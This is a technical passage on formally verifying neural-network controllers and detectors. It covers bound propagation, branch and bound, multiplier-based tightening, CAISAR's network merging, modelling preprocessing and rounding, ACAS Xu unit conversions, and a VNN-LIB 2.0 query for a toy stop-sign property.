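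In step 3, x1 receives a coefficient of 2 from one branch and −0.5 from the other, and the method adds them before using the range of x1. On a general graph, it processes a node only after collecting the coefficients from every node that uses that node's output. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) extended linear bounds to general computation graphs in this way and automated their derivation. Before that, programmers had mostly implemented the bounds by hand for particular types of network. The resulting library, auto_LiRPA, computes the bounds in α,β-CROWN. According to Li and colleagues, a pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

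Adding up the branches matters even more for a Lyapunov condition, which compares two quantities that depend on the same state. Suppose x is a single number between 0.5 and 1, x′ = 0.9·x, V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.05. Then F = 0.9·x − 0.95·x. Interval bounds treat the two terms separately. Since 0.9·x is at most 0.9 and 0.95·x is at least 0.475, they give only F ≤ 0.425. Linear bounds combine the coefficients into −0.05·x and give F ≤ −0.025, which proves that V shrinks.

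### Branch and bound over an "or"

The bound of 0.25 is too low to prove that the toy controller brakes whenever the detector fires. That property is equivalent to "g < 0.5 or f ≥ 0.9". On the box from 0.5 to 1, the verifier has only the bounds g ≤ 1 and f ≥ 0.25, so it can't prove either condition for the whole box.

The verifier therefore splits the box and tries again on each part. A part is finished as soon as one alternative holds everywhere in it, and different parts can use different alternatives. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, partly because fewer ReLUs can switch inside them. Li and colleagues describe two rules for choosing where to cut. One halves the longest side, and the other halves the side with the largest product of length and coefficient in the linear bound, since that side lowers the bound most. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The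 verifier also searches for counterexamples before and during the splitting, to avoid long proof attempts on false claims.

A verifier that treats the alternatives separately has to use small squares along the boundary between them. In a square with side length h and upper right corner (0.5, 1), the detector fires at that corner, so "g < 0.5" does not hold on the whole square, and the verifier has to prove f ≥ 0.9 on all of it. The smallest f in the square is 1 − 3·h, at the lower left corner, so the proof works only if h is at most 1/30. A verifier that starts from the unit square and keeps halving both sides has to go down to 1/32 there, although every point satisfies the property by a clear margin.

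The Lyapunov query is similarly hard to verify at the target, where V(x) and V(x′) are both zero. F is exactly zero there, so any looseness in the bound makes the proof fail. Yang and colleagues made the verifier cut boxes at the target, because the bounds have to be tightest there. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) instead excludes a small set around the target where V is below a second level. Li and colleagues' continuous-time theorem for this approach guarantees that the system enters the small set in finite time and stays there, but not that it reaches the target.

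### What the proofs covered

Yang and colleagues verified five combinations of system and sensor. The numbers in brackets are the neurons in each layer:

| System | What the controller sees | Inputs to the query | Controller | Observer | V | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | full state | 2 | (8, 8, 8, 8) | none | network (16, 16, 8) | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | full state | 2 | (8, 8, 8, 8) | none | network (16, 16, 8) | 39 seconds |
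| Drone moving in a vertical plane | full state | 6 | (8, 8) | none | quadratic | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum | angle only | 4 | (8, 8, 8) | (8, 8) | quadratic | 94 seconds |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | six lidar distances | 8 | (8, 8) | (8, 8) | quadratic | 8.9 hours |

All five ended in proofs, whereas most of Xie and colleagues' queries ended in counterexamples. The main reason is probably that Yang and colleagues trained the controller, the observer and V together to satisfy the implication. A gradient-based search, which needs little compute, found states that violated the implication, and training continued on those states. The verifier, which needs more compute, ran only after training, when it also searched for the largest level ρ that it could prove.

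The networks are tiny, and the antecedent is a neural network only in the two fastest rows. The drone takes much longer mainly because its query has more inputs to split. The regions are also modest. With lidar, the drone's box allows the height to differ from the target by up to 0.1 metres and the tilt by up to 36 degrees. Yang and colleagues name the number of dimensions as the main limit and leave cameras to future work. A stop-sign property over a 16 × 16 image has 256 inputs, far too many to cover by splitting the input box.

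They also ran their verifier on controllers from an earlier tool, DITL, which verifies with integer programming. DITL was slightly faster on the pendulum, taking 7.8 seconds while their verifier took 11.3. On a six-dimensional model of an aircraft that takes off vertically, DITL took 1,935 seconds and their verifier took 217.

During this comparison they found a mistake in DITL's query for the aircraft. The query was meant to leave out only states in which all six coordinates are within 0.1 of the target, but the code left out every state in which any coordinate is that close. If each coordinate ranges from −1 to 1, the intended region contains nearly all of the box, while the coded region contains 0.9⁶ of it, or about 53%. Even a sound verifier can prove the wrong statement if the query is written incorrectly. DITL's developers corrected the code, but Yang and colleagues found that it then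 failed to finish training a controller for the aircraft.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed a related benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, which the annual competition has included. Its graph has 275 parameters and six inputs. Ladner and colleagues list 80 queries for 2026 with a total time limit of 0.6 hours, or about 27 seconds each. Each query covers a random ring of states where V lies between two levels. The team trained the controller and V with the method of *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), which uses the verifier's bounds during training.

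LSNC-ReLU also replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that tools without support for sines and cosines can run the queries. The physics model is then a learned specification network, and the theorem applies to a drone that moves as this network predicts. Extending the theorem to the original equations would require bounding the network's error and showing that V still shrinks despite it.

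Another benchmark, cersyve, has twelve queries on safety certificates. Its developers merged the certificate, the controller and the physics into a single network file before submitting it, so the tools can treat it as one network.

### Using the antecedent to tighten the bounds

The verifier has to split near (0.5, 1) only because it bounds f over the whole box, including points where the detector is off. It would need far fewer boxes if it could use the constraint that the detector fires. On the box from 0.5 to 1, firing means x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5. Under this constraint, the linear bound 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1.25 is at least 1.5 · 1.5 − 1.25 = 1.0. This proves the property at 0.9 without any split and matches the exact minimum from the integer program.

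Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, developed a way to do this within bound propagation, called INVPROP. It uses a multiplier. Wherever the detector fires, g − 0.5 is at least zero, so subtracting a multiple of it can't raise f. For every γ ≥ 0 and every input on which the detector fires,

f ≥ f − γ·(g − 0.5)

The right-hand side is an ordinary output of the merged graph, and the verifier can bound it over the whole box without any condition. The quality of the bound depends on γ:

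| γ | Lower bound on f where the detector fires |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.75 |

With γ = 0 the antecedent has no effect. At γ = 1.5 the coefficients of x1 and x2 cancel, and the bound is exactly 1.0. Every γ gives a valid bound, so the tool can search for the best γ by gradient ascent without risking soundness.

α,β-CROWN already used multipliers for its own case splits. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, fixing a ReLU to "on" may not tighten linear bounds by itself, because the method bounds each neuron independently. A multiplier β carries the constraint "this argument is at least zero" into the rest of the calculation. INVPROP extends the idea from splits inside the network to conditions on its output.

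The single-output form from the previous section gets some of the same benefit. The ReLU that expresses its "or" has a lower bound with an adjustable slope. With slope a, the satisfaction function is at least a·(0.5 − g) + (1 − a)·(f − 0.9), a weighted average of the two alternatives. On the same box, a = 0.6 gives a lower bound of 0.04, which is enough for a proof even though neither alternative holds throughout the box. But this combines the alternatives only at the last node and leaves all earlier bounds unchanged.

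Those earlier bounds matter too. Suppose that the verifier starts from the whole unit square. Both of the controller's ReLUs can then switch, and the best linear bound under x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 is only 0.75. The detector's own ReLU can switch as well, so at first the verifier doesn't even have the constraint x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5. It can get there in rounds:

1. The detector's sum, s3 = x1 + x2 − 1, lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU output is at most 0.5·s3 + 0.5. Firing requires an output of at least 0.5, so s3 must be at least 0.
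2. The detector's ReLU is therefore on, and its output equals s3. Firing now requires s3 ≥ 0.5, which is x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5.
3. Neither input can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.5. The unit square shrinks to the box from 0.5 to 1.
4. On the smaller box, the controller's first ReLU is always on and the range of the second has halved. The bound on f rises from 0.75 to 1.0.

INVPROP repeats such rounds over all layers, because improving any bound can improve the others. In one test, Kotha and colleagues computed an enclosure of the states that would lead a simple moving object into an obstacle ten steps later. Their enclosure had 1.46 times the volume of the true set, compared with more than 4,000 times for an earlier tool. The repeated rounds shrank the enclosure by about four orders of magnitude, which explains much of the difference.

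The gains were much smaller for local robustness, where the output condition is that the network misclassifies the image. On four networks that classify digits, with 50 images each, INVPROP raised the number of proofs from 149 to 154. On an object detector with 167,000 neurons, the number rose from 48 to 54 out of 116 hard queries. A robustness query covers only inputs close to a single image, so its bounds are already fairly tight. The bounds for a stop-sign property over all images start much looser, so the output condition can tighten them more.

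Updating every layer takes time that grows with the square of the network's depth, while the time for an ordinary pass grows in proportion to depth. For the object detector, Kotha and colleagues updated only the last two intermediate layers.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed for the updates. It uses linear bounds the verifier has already computed to cut away parts of a box that can't contain a counterexample. On the toy box from 0.5 to 1, a counterexample needs x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 for the detector to fire. It also needs 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1.25 < 0.9, or x1 + x2 below about 1.43, for f to be too low. No point satisfies both, so the verifier can discard the whole box.

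The method has two variants. Relaxed clipping replaces what is left of a box with the smallest box around it, as in round 3 above, and then updates all the stored bounds. Complete clipping keeps the exact cut and computes the best multiplier for each neuron's bound. With one constraint, it finds this multiplier without a general solver by sorting the values at which a coefficient changes sign, such as 1.5 in the table. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 2.47 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi at similar accuracy.

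In the best case, clipping removed 96% of the subproblems. In its entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the α,β-CROWN team reports that problem size and running time both fell by over 50% for Lyapunov functions. CORA, another tool in the 2026 competition, also uses the property to narrow down the inputs. Its developers write in Ladner and colleagues that it repeatedly encloses the set of inputs that could still be unsafe.

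None of these experiments used a separately trained image detector as the antecedent, and a deep detector may be harder to exploit than a small network V. In the toy example, the relaxed detector at first gave only x1 + x2 ≥ 1 instead of 1.5, and one more round corrected this. With many layers of unstable neurons, the first bounds on the detector can be so loose that requiring the detector to fire excludes no images, so further rounds cannot tighten the bounds.

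## CAISAR: merging networks and their preprocessing into one file

α,β-CROWN can verify a merged graph, but somebody has to build the graph first. The developers of the cersyve benchmark did this themselves before submitting their files. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, present a program that does it automatically. Users write a property that can mention several networks and do arithmetic on their inputs, and CAISAR turns it into a single network file and a simple query that existing verifiers can read.

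The same technique can include preprocessing (scaling, resizing and cropping the raw input) in the query. Product queries often need this because a controller and a detector from different developers rarely take images in the same form.

CAISAR comes from CEA-List, a French research institute, and builds on Why3, an established platform for proving ordinary programs correct. Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues reported in *CAISAR* (2022) that it could already verify pipelines of several models, such as a neural network that passes its outputs to a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. Automatic merging was added in version 2.0, in June 2024, according to the release notes in OCaml's *package caisar* (2025).

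### From a formula to one network

Alberti and colleagues explain the merging with two networks. The first, nn1, has one input and one output, and the second, nn2, has two inputs and one output. The property is:

for all x0, x1 and ε within given bounds: nn2(nn1(x1), x1 + ε) + nn1(x0) > 0

The first version of VNN-LIB can't express this, because the formula does arithmetic on an input, uses two networks and feeds the output of one into the other. CAISAR therefore moves everything to the left of the ">" sign into a new network, nn3. To do this, CAISAR uses its own graph format, which closely follows ONNX. Each node in the graph is an operator, and the edges carry the data.

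As a numerical example of these steps, let nn1(a) = ReLU(2·a − 1), nn2(a, b) = ReLU(b − a), x0 = 0.8, x1 = 0.7 and ε = 0.1.

1. The three variables become one input vector, (x0, x1, ε) = (0.8, 0.7, 0.1).
2. Three Gather nodes, which select entries of a vector by position, pick out 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1.
3. An Add node computes x1 + ε = 0.8.
4. CAISAR inserts a copy of nn1 and replaces its input node with the Gather node for x1. This copy outputs 0.4.
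5. A Concat node joins 0.4 and 0.8 into the two-entry vector that nn2 expects, and CAISAR substitutes this node for the input of nn2. The output of nn2 is 0.4.
6. A second copy of nn1 reads x0 and outputs 0.6.
7. A last Add node gives 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, the output of nn3.

The property is now "for all x0, x1 and ε within the bounds: nn3(x0, x1, ε) > 0", which has the form that VNN-LIB supports. The new property is equivalent to the old one because nn3 computes the expression it replaced. The graph needs both copies of nn1 because they take different inputs.

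The stop-sign property doesn't require a second copy of anything. The merged network can output both f and g, so the query only needs to contain the comparisons with their thresholds.

To find the parts it should move, CAISAR searches the formula from the top for operations that VNN-LIB lacks. If the graph has an equivalent operator, CAISAR adds the nodes to the graph and deletes the operation from the formula. Users can save the merged network as an ONNX file, run it on test inputs, and compare the results with those of the original networks. This would catch a merging mistake that no verifier could detect.

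### What does not fit into the graph

A graph has a fixed number of nodes, so CAISAR needs the length of every vector before it starts. A property about images of any size would need a separate query for each size. Like Vehicle, CAISAR excludes alternating quantifiers.

Conditionals are a separate problem because few verifiers support ONNX's If operator, and working around it often means splitting the property into more queries. Alberti and colleagues therefore translate only simple linear arithmetic. A preprocessing step such as "brighten the image if it is too dark" would probably need the If operator, but an implication between two outputs doesn't, since the query or a ReLU can express it.

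The translation also flattens its inputs into separate numbers, while verifiers are usually optimised for large tensors, the multi-dimensional arrays that hold whole images or layers. A 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers. If normalising each one takes a Gather, a subtraction and a division, the graph grows by about 450,000 nodes, although two tensor operations could normalise the whole image.

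Alberti and colleagues leave open how much of a specification should go into the network. Moving more of it there gives users more freedom but can make the query harder to solve. Roy and colleagues object to merging and instead let a query declare several networks.

### When "x1 = x2" is the wrong link

Xie and colleagues linked the controller and the detector by requiring their input vectors to be equal. If one network reads 32 × 32 pixels and the other 64 × 64, the vectors have different lengths and cannot be equal, which somebody will notice immediately. A mismatch in scale is more dangerous when the sizes agree, because the query still runs but gives a wrong answer.

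Suppose the toy controller was trained on inputs from −1 to 1, so the car's software converts each raw value r to 2·r − 1 before the controller reads it. The detector reads r itself. If the query makes the two network inputs equal, the controller treats a value v as the raw value (v + 1)/2. The detector fires at (1, 0.5), but the controller responds as if the image were (1, 0.75), where f is 1.5, the lowest value the verifier can find while the detector fires. The verifier would therefore wrongly conclude that the property holds for a braking threshold of 1.1, although the real controller outputs only 1.0 on the image (1, 0.5) and doesn't brake.

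The remedy is to compute both network inputs from one raw input r. If p1 is the controller's preprocessing and p2 the detector's, the property becomes

for all r in the input region: if g(p2(r)) ≥ 0.5, then f(p1(r)) ≥ 0.9

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "embedding gap" for the difference between the quantities people care about and the vectors a network takes as input. Its examples include normalising and resizing. A query over two networks has two such gaps, and it has to relate both networks' input vectors to the same original quantities.

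The best choice for r is usually the last point where the two pipelines still share their data. The query can leave out all earlier steps, because a proof for every r in a box covers whatever those steps can produce. The Audi proof left out the early layers for the same reason.

Starting as late as possible also reduces the number of inputs. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) describes a network that finds the centre of a track. To make it small enough to verify, its developers shrank the colour images from 224 × 224 to 112 × 112 pixels and converted them to greyscale before passing them to the network, which left 12,544 input values. If a detector for the same task took the original colour images as input, r would have to be the original image, which has twelve times as many values.

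### Four pixels, two networks

The toy example can show the whole construction. Let r consist of four pixels, r1 to r4, each between 0 and 1. The controller reads a smaller image made of two averages:

x1 = (r1 + r2)/2 and x2 = (r3 + r4)/2

Its formula for f is the same as before. The new detector reads all four pixels and computes

g = ReLU(r1 + r2 + r3 + r4 − 2)

The detector fires when g ≥ 1, that is, when the four pixels add up to at least 3. Their sum is 2·x1 + 2·x2, so this is again the condition x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5. The smallest f at which the detector fires is therefore still 1.0, for example at r = (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5), where the controller receives (1, 0.5). The property holds at a braking threshold of 0.9.

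Without the link through r, the verifier can choose four pixels for the detector and two unrelated averages for the controller. It could return (1, 1, 1, 1) for the detector, which gives g = 2, and (0, 0) for the controller, which gives f = 0. This counterexample is spurious because no image is both completely bright and completely dark. An engineer would have to compute the averages of the detector's pixels, which are (1, 1) rather than (0, 0), to detect the error.

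### Preprocessing as affine layers

The averages in this example are an affine step, so a verifier can treat them as one more layer of the controller. Many common preprocessing steps have this form, p(r) = A·r + c, where A is a fixed table of weights and c is a fixed list of numbers:

| Step | What each output number is |
| --- | --- |
| Normalising | one input number minus a constant, divided by another constant |
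| Cropping at a fixed position | a copy of one input number |
| Converting to greyscale | a weighted sum of red, green and blue, such as 0.299·R + 0.587·G + 0.114·B |
| Shrinking by averages | the mean of a block of pixels |

Other standard resizing methods, such as bilinear and bicubic interpolation, also fit. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) breaks resizing into four phases. The last phase computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of nearby old pixels, and the weights depend only on the positions and the chosen method, not on the picture.

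Chaining affine steps gives another affine step, and the network's own first layer is usually affine before its ReLUs. If that layer computes W·x + b, the whole chain reduces to

W·(A·r + c) + b = (W·A)·r + (W·c + b)

This is a first layer that has different weights and takes r directly as input. It has no more ReLUs than the original, so the number of on-off patterns does not grow.

Researchers put such layers in front of networks before CAISAR. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) introduced layers for changes in brightness, contrast, hue and rotation, so that existing verifiers could handle these changes. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) treats convolution, subsampling and average pooling as linear layers and prepends a layer that compresses the image.

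In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues applied this to a prototype classifier from Airbus. It has about 8,000 ReLUs and sorts 32 × 32 greyscale images into aircraft, vehicles, people and scenes with no object. To model a change in brightness, they added one input b and connected it to every pixel with weight 1, so each pixel becomes x′ + b. For contrast, each pixel becomes (x′ − μ)·c + μ, where μ is a fixed mean and c is the contrast strength.

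The contrast formula is affine in c only if the image x′ is fixed. If both can vary, the formula multiplies two unknowns, which most verifiers can't handle. The researchers therefore built a separate network for each image, which left c as the only free input. They could not combine contrast with noise, but every contrast query finished. With noise and brightness together, the analysis timed out on 48 of 1,145 images, even with up to 80 hours per image.

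Other steps look affine, but their parameters depend on the image. Examples are dividing an image by its own standard deviation, and cropping when software first has to find the object. The Airbus images are crops centred on a runway object, so a query about that classifier has to start after the crop or include the program that chose its position.

The starting point also affects what a robustness proof means. Elboher and colleagues changed the pixels of the small images that the network reads. If the resizing had used plain averages, a proof that allows each small pixel to change by up to ε would also cover changes of up to ε in every camera pixel, because an average can't change by more than the pixels it averages. Bicubic resizing has some negative weights, so the same camera changes can change a small pixel by more than ε, and the proof would not cover all of them.

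### The weights have to come from the real software

Two software libraries can give different results for what looks like the same preprocessing step. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) shows this with a synthetic 6 × 6 pixel image, which came out entirely black after nearest-neighbour resizing in Pillow and entirely white in OpenCV. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026) lists differences in how libraries crop and round when given equivalent requests.

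The number of resizing steps can also matter. Shocher points out that halving an image twice generally doesn't give the same result as reducing it to a quarter of its size in one step. Plain block averaging is an exception. If the controller's images pass through two resizers and the detector's through one, the query has to reproduce each chain step by step, not just the final sizes.

In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) studied resizers that multiply the pixels by whole-number weights, add up the results and round. The exact weights can be recovered. The researchers rebuilt the resizing step for 28 combinations of method and size ratio, and 27 of the reconstructions matched the library's output bit for bit.

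### Rounding and compression

Rounding is not affine, and no ReLU layer can reproduce it exactly, because rounding has jumps and a ReLU network computes a continuous function. A verifier can instead allow for a rounding error. If an image has 256 brightness levels between 0 and 1, rounding changes a pixel by at most half a level, or 1/510. The query therefore adds to each rounded pixel a free error variable e between −1/510 and 1/510.

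If the software in the four-pixel example rounds both averages before the controller reads them, the query has six free inputs: the four pixels and two rounding errors. The lowest f at which the detector fires falls from 1.0 to 1 − 3/510, or about 0.994, because near (1, 0.5) the controller's output changes as fast as x1 and twice as fast as x2. The property still holds at 0.9.

This method is sound because the real rounding error always lies within the allowed range. But it loses completeness because the verifier may use errors that rounding would never produce for that image. Each rounded pixel also adds an input, though one with a small range.

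Compression adds much larger errors. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) lists the steps of JPEG, which separates brightness from colour, reduces the colour resolution, cuts both into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and converts each block into coefficients that describe its patterns. This conversion is linear, but JPEG then rounds the coefficients, often coarsely. Rounding a coefficient to the nearest multiple of 16 can cause an error of up to 8, which spreads over all 64 pixels of the block.

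If both networks read the decompressed image, r can be that image and the query doesn't need to include JPEG. If only one does, for example because the car's controller reads the camera directly while the detector runs on stored video, the query needs an error variable for every coefficient, and the resulting images may differ so much that the proof fails.

### Details that only one network can see

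When two networks read different versions of an image, one may receive information that the other lacks. In the toy example, the images (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) both reach the controller as (0.5, 0). A detector that fires when r1 − r2 ≥ 0.5 would fire on the first but not the second. A controller that reads the averages can't distinguish the two images, so it can meet the requirement only by braking for both.

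Cakiroglu and colleagues built such pairs for resizers in real use. With bicubic resizing to half size, adding the pattern 1, −3, 3, −1 to four neighbouring columns of pixels doesn't change the small image. In one pair, one picture contains three marks and the other contains two, but after resizing they are identical in every bit. For all three vision-language models for which they built pairs, both pictures reached the model as the same data.

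Some resizers don't allow this trick. With the Lanczos method at half size, the smallest such pattern would need a change of 63,150 brightness levels, far more than the 255 available. The patterns are also rare in nature. The researchers resized 200 benchmark images to a suitable size and could hide a pattern in 48 of them, but the marks were clearly legible in only eight.

A product query over all images includes unnatural ones. If the detector reads the full image and the controller reads a smaller version, the verifier may return a counterexample that depends on a pattern lost in the reduction. Such a counterexample is genuine, but retraining the controller can fix it only by making it also brake on the harmless image that reduces to the same input. The alternatives are to give the controller a larger image or to give the detector the same reduced version, which would make it miss the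 same details.

### Feet and radians

A property's units can cause mistakes even with only one network. Researchers often test verifiers on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network's inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Engineers state the requirements in feet, radians and feet per second. But the version of the networks used in the annual competition takes shifted and rescaled values, as MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* explains.

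The first of the standard properties, φ1, covers encounters in which the other aircraft is far away and much slower. It requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a limit. In these networks a lower score means a stronger recommendation. To convert a number, one subtracts the shift and divides by the scale:

| Quantity | Condition in physical units | Shift | Scale | Condition for the network |
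| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | at least 55,947.691 feet | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | at least 0.6 |
| Own speed | at least 1,145 feet per second | 650 | 1,100 | at least 0.45 |
| Other aircraft's speed | at most 60 feet per second | 600 | 1,200 | at most −0.45 |
| Score for "clear of conflict" | at most 1,500 | 7.52 | 373.95 | at most 3.991 |

An aviation expert can check the second column but not the last. Mistakes are easy to make because the networks come in two versions. According to MathWorks, the other version takes physical units directly, so a distance input of 0.6 would mean 0.6 feet.

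The user writes the shifts and scales into the property, and CAISAR adds them to the network as nodes. The query then contains the numbers from the second column, and any counterexample is also in feet and radians.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, close the same gap without changing the network. Their example is a car that has to stay on a road in a crosswind. Its controller reads the current and the previous position, n1 and n2, which the software has converted from metres to a scale from 0 to 1 by adding 4 and dividing by 8. The specification, in metres, says that if both positions are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the controller's output y must satisfy

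−1.25 < y + 2·(current position) − (previous position) < 1.25

The compiler replaces each position with 8·n − 4. The input limits become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the condition becomes

2.75 < y + 16·n1 − 8·n2 < 5.25

The verifier receives two queries, one for each way to violate this, and the original network file, so it has no extra nodes to process. The compiler also converts counterexamples back into metres. Daggitt and colleagues used the proof assistant Agda to prove that the translation into queries is sound.

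This works well when each raw quantity corresponds to one network input. Resizing an image combines many pixels into each input, so the raw variables are harder to eliminate. Daggitt and colleagues write that keeping the procedure efficient for tens of thousands of inputs adds considerable complexity. For images, an extra layer is probably simpler.

### What happened on ACAS Xu

Alberti and colleagues ran ten ACAS Xu properties twice, once with normalised numbers and once in physical units with the conversion built into the network. Each property concerns a single network. They used several verifiers, including Marabou, which they ran both as the plain solver and through its Python interface, maraboupy.

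| Verifier | Normalised numbers | Physical units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PyRAT | 6 proofs, 4 timeouts | 2 proofs, 8 timeouts |
| nnenum | 8 proofs, 2 counterexamples | 6 proofs, 1 counterexample, 3 crashes |
| maraboupy | 6 proofs, 2 counterexamples, 2 timeouts | 4 counterexamples, 6 timeouts |
| Marabou | 6 proofs, 1 counterexample, 2 timeouts, 1 crash | 10 crashes |

None of PyRAT's answers switched between proof and counterexample, but four of its six proofs became timeouts. The proof of φ10, which had taken 13 seconds, didn't finish in about four minutes. Plain Marabou failed on every query in physical units because it doesn't support the Concat operator.

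The conversion can't have made the problem much harder. It is affine, so it could be merged into the first layer using the formula given earlier, leaving a network with the same ReLUs and slightly different weights. Alberti and colleagues blame the many one-dimensional nodes. The nnenum results suggest that the difficulty comes from how a tool handles the file. nnenum gave the same answer as before on seven properties and took at most nine seconds for each. Its three crashes came from a known bug in the part that reads ONNX files.

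Physical units might also interfere with how a verifier splits its input region. The distance ranges over 60,760 feet and each angle over 6.28 radians, so a tool that always halves the longest side would have to halve the distance range 14 times before it cut an angle. This may not explain PyRAT's timeouts, because Girard-Satabin and colleagues say PyRAT ranks inputs by their estimated influence as well as their width. Folding the conversion into the first layer and running PyRAT again would show how much of the delay comes from the extra nodes.

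The maraboupy results are more worrying. In physical units, it reported counterexamples for φ4, φ5 and φ9, all of which it had proved with normalised numbers. nnenum had also proved all three, and PyRAT had proved φ4 and φ9. For the normalised version of φ10, which the other three tools proved, maraboupy reported a counterexample and warned about a loss of numerical accuracy. CAISAR writes its specifications in double precision, while the ACAS Xu networks use single precision, which may have contributed. Alberti and colleagues reported the discrepancy between the two versions of Marabou to its developers.

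An engineer could check a suspicious counterexample by applying the conversion to it and running the original network on the result. CAISAR also sent the same property to several verifiers, and their disagreement revealed the mistake.

### Support vector machines and pairs of networks

CAISAR can also translate a support vector machine into its graph format, so a detector in a product query does not have to be a neural network. Alberti and colleagues tested the translation on a digit classifier, checking its robustness on ten images. PyRAT, run on the translated model, gave the same result for every image as SAVer, a verifier made for support vector machines. PyRAT took about 20 seconds per image, while SAVer took about 0.05 seconds.

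Alberti and colleagues stress that CAISAR works with verifiers as they are, but this wasn't quite true of an earlier release of their experiments. *Artifact for CAV submission 169* (2025) includes patches for two verifiers and says that they "somewhat" contradict the claim. The patches change only how the verifiers read the problem, not how they solve it. One lets Marabou accept inputs of different shapes. The other lets nnenum accept an input that appears more than once in the graph, as happens when a controller and a detector branch off from the same image.

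Two experiments involved more than one network. In the first, one network's output was the input of another, and the second network had to keep the correct label when each number in the first network's input changed by up to 0.01. Three verifiers each had an hour to check this property. PyRAT and nnenum timed out, and maraboupy reported that the property was false. Alberti and colleagues think maraboupy most likely found a counterexample, but it made errors on ACAS Xu, which is a reason to check the counterexample by running it through the networks.

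In the second experiment, the verifiers had to check whether the first outputs of two networks stayed within 0.125 of each other when both received the same five inputs between 0 and 1. Every verifier timed out. Xie and colleagues' solver had settled similar comparisons by finding counterexamples, though only on small networks. Alberti and colleagues don't give the sizes of their networks, so it is hard to tell whether the merging, the verifiers or the properties caused the timeouts. The proofs they obtained from edited graphs all concern a single model.

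## VNN-LIB 2.0: keeping the networks separate and linking them in the query

CAISAR builds a new network file because most verifiers read queries about only one network. VNN-LIB 2.0 instead changes the query language, so that a user can declare several networks in one query and state how their inputs relate, without changing the network files. Two master's students at the University of Western Australia, Ann Roy and Allen Antony, did much of the work. Their supervisor asked for comments on a draft in *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) and announced the finished version that December in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025).

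### The case for and against merging

A VNN-LIB 1.0 query is a list of constraints on numbered variables. Variables that begin with X are entries of the network's input, and those that begin with Y are entries of its output. The query doesn't name the network because it involves only one.

People who needed more than this put it into the network file. Ladner and colleagues list several examples among the 2026 competition's benchmarks:

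- cGAN joins an image generator to a second network, which estimates how far away the vehicle in the generated picture is. The verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the distance that the generator received as input.
- LinearizeNN has output limits that depend on the input. Its developers cite the limits of VNN-LIB as the reason for adding a connection that copies the inputs to the outputs.
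- ml4acopf predicts settings for a power grid. The file also contains the formulas that check these settings, because VNN-LIB has no sines or cosines.

Roy and colleagues object to merging networks into one file because a solver then can't share bounds between copies of a network, and because the merged file is not the one that runs in the product.

Sharing bounds helps when a property runs the same network twice. For example, to check that the toy controller is monotone, a solver compares the controller's outputs at two points in the unit square. The input to the controller's first ReLU ranges from −1 to 2 in both copies, so the solver can compute this range once if it is told that they are copies. Sharing doesn't help with the stop-sign property, because the controller and the detector have no weights in common.

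Every merged query checks a different file from the one that is deployed. An engineer who approves a car wants a proof about the file in the car, so with a merged file they must also trust the program that did the merging. The nodes that merging adds can also cause problems, as the ACAS Xu experiments with CAISAR showed.

Merging the networks into one file lets existing verifiers run unchanged, as long as they support the operators in that file. It also simplifies the query. In a merged toy file with inputs x1 and x2 and outputs f and g, both branches read the same input nodes, which removes the risk of forgetting to link them. Some properties still require merging. VNN-LIB 2.0 offers only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the power-grid benchmark still needs its sines and cosines in the merged file.

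A solver can also merge the networks itself after reading a 2.0 query. Agate, a new tool in the 2026 competition, combines the networks and the property into a single model before it starts verification. With this approach, the user supplies the deployed files, and the solver's developer is responsible for merging them correctly.

### The stop-sign property as a query

A VNN-LIB 2.0 query consists of a version number, one or more network declarations, and a list of assertions. For the toy controller and detector, it looks like this:

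```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network controller
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output F real [1]))

(declare-network detector
  (declare-input  Z real [2])
  (declare-output G real [1]))

; input region
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))

; both networks read the same input
(assert (== X[0] Z[0]))
(assert (== X[1] Z[1]))

; the detector fires and the controller does not brake
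(assert (>= G[0] 0.5))
(assert (< F[0] 0.9))
```

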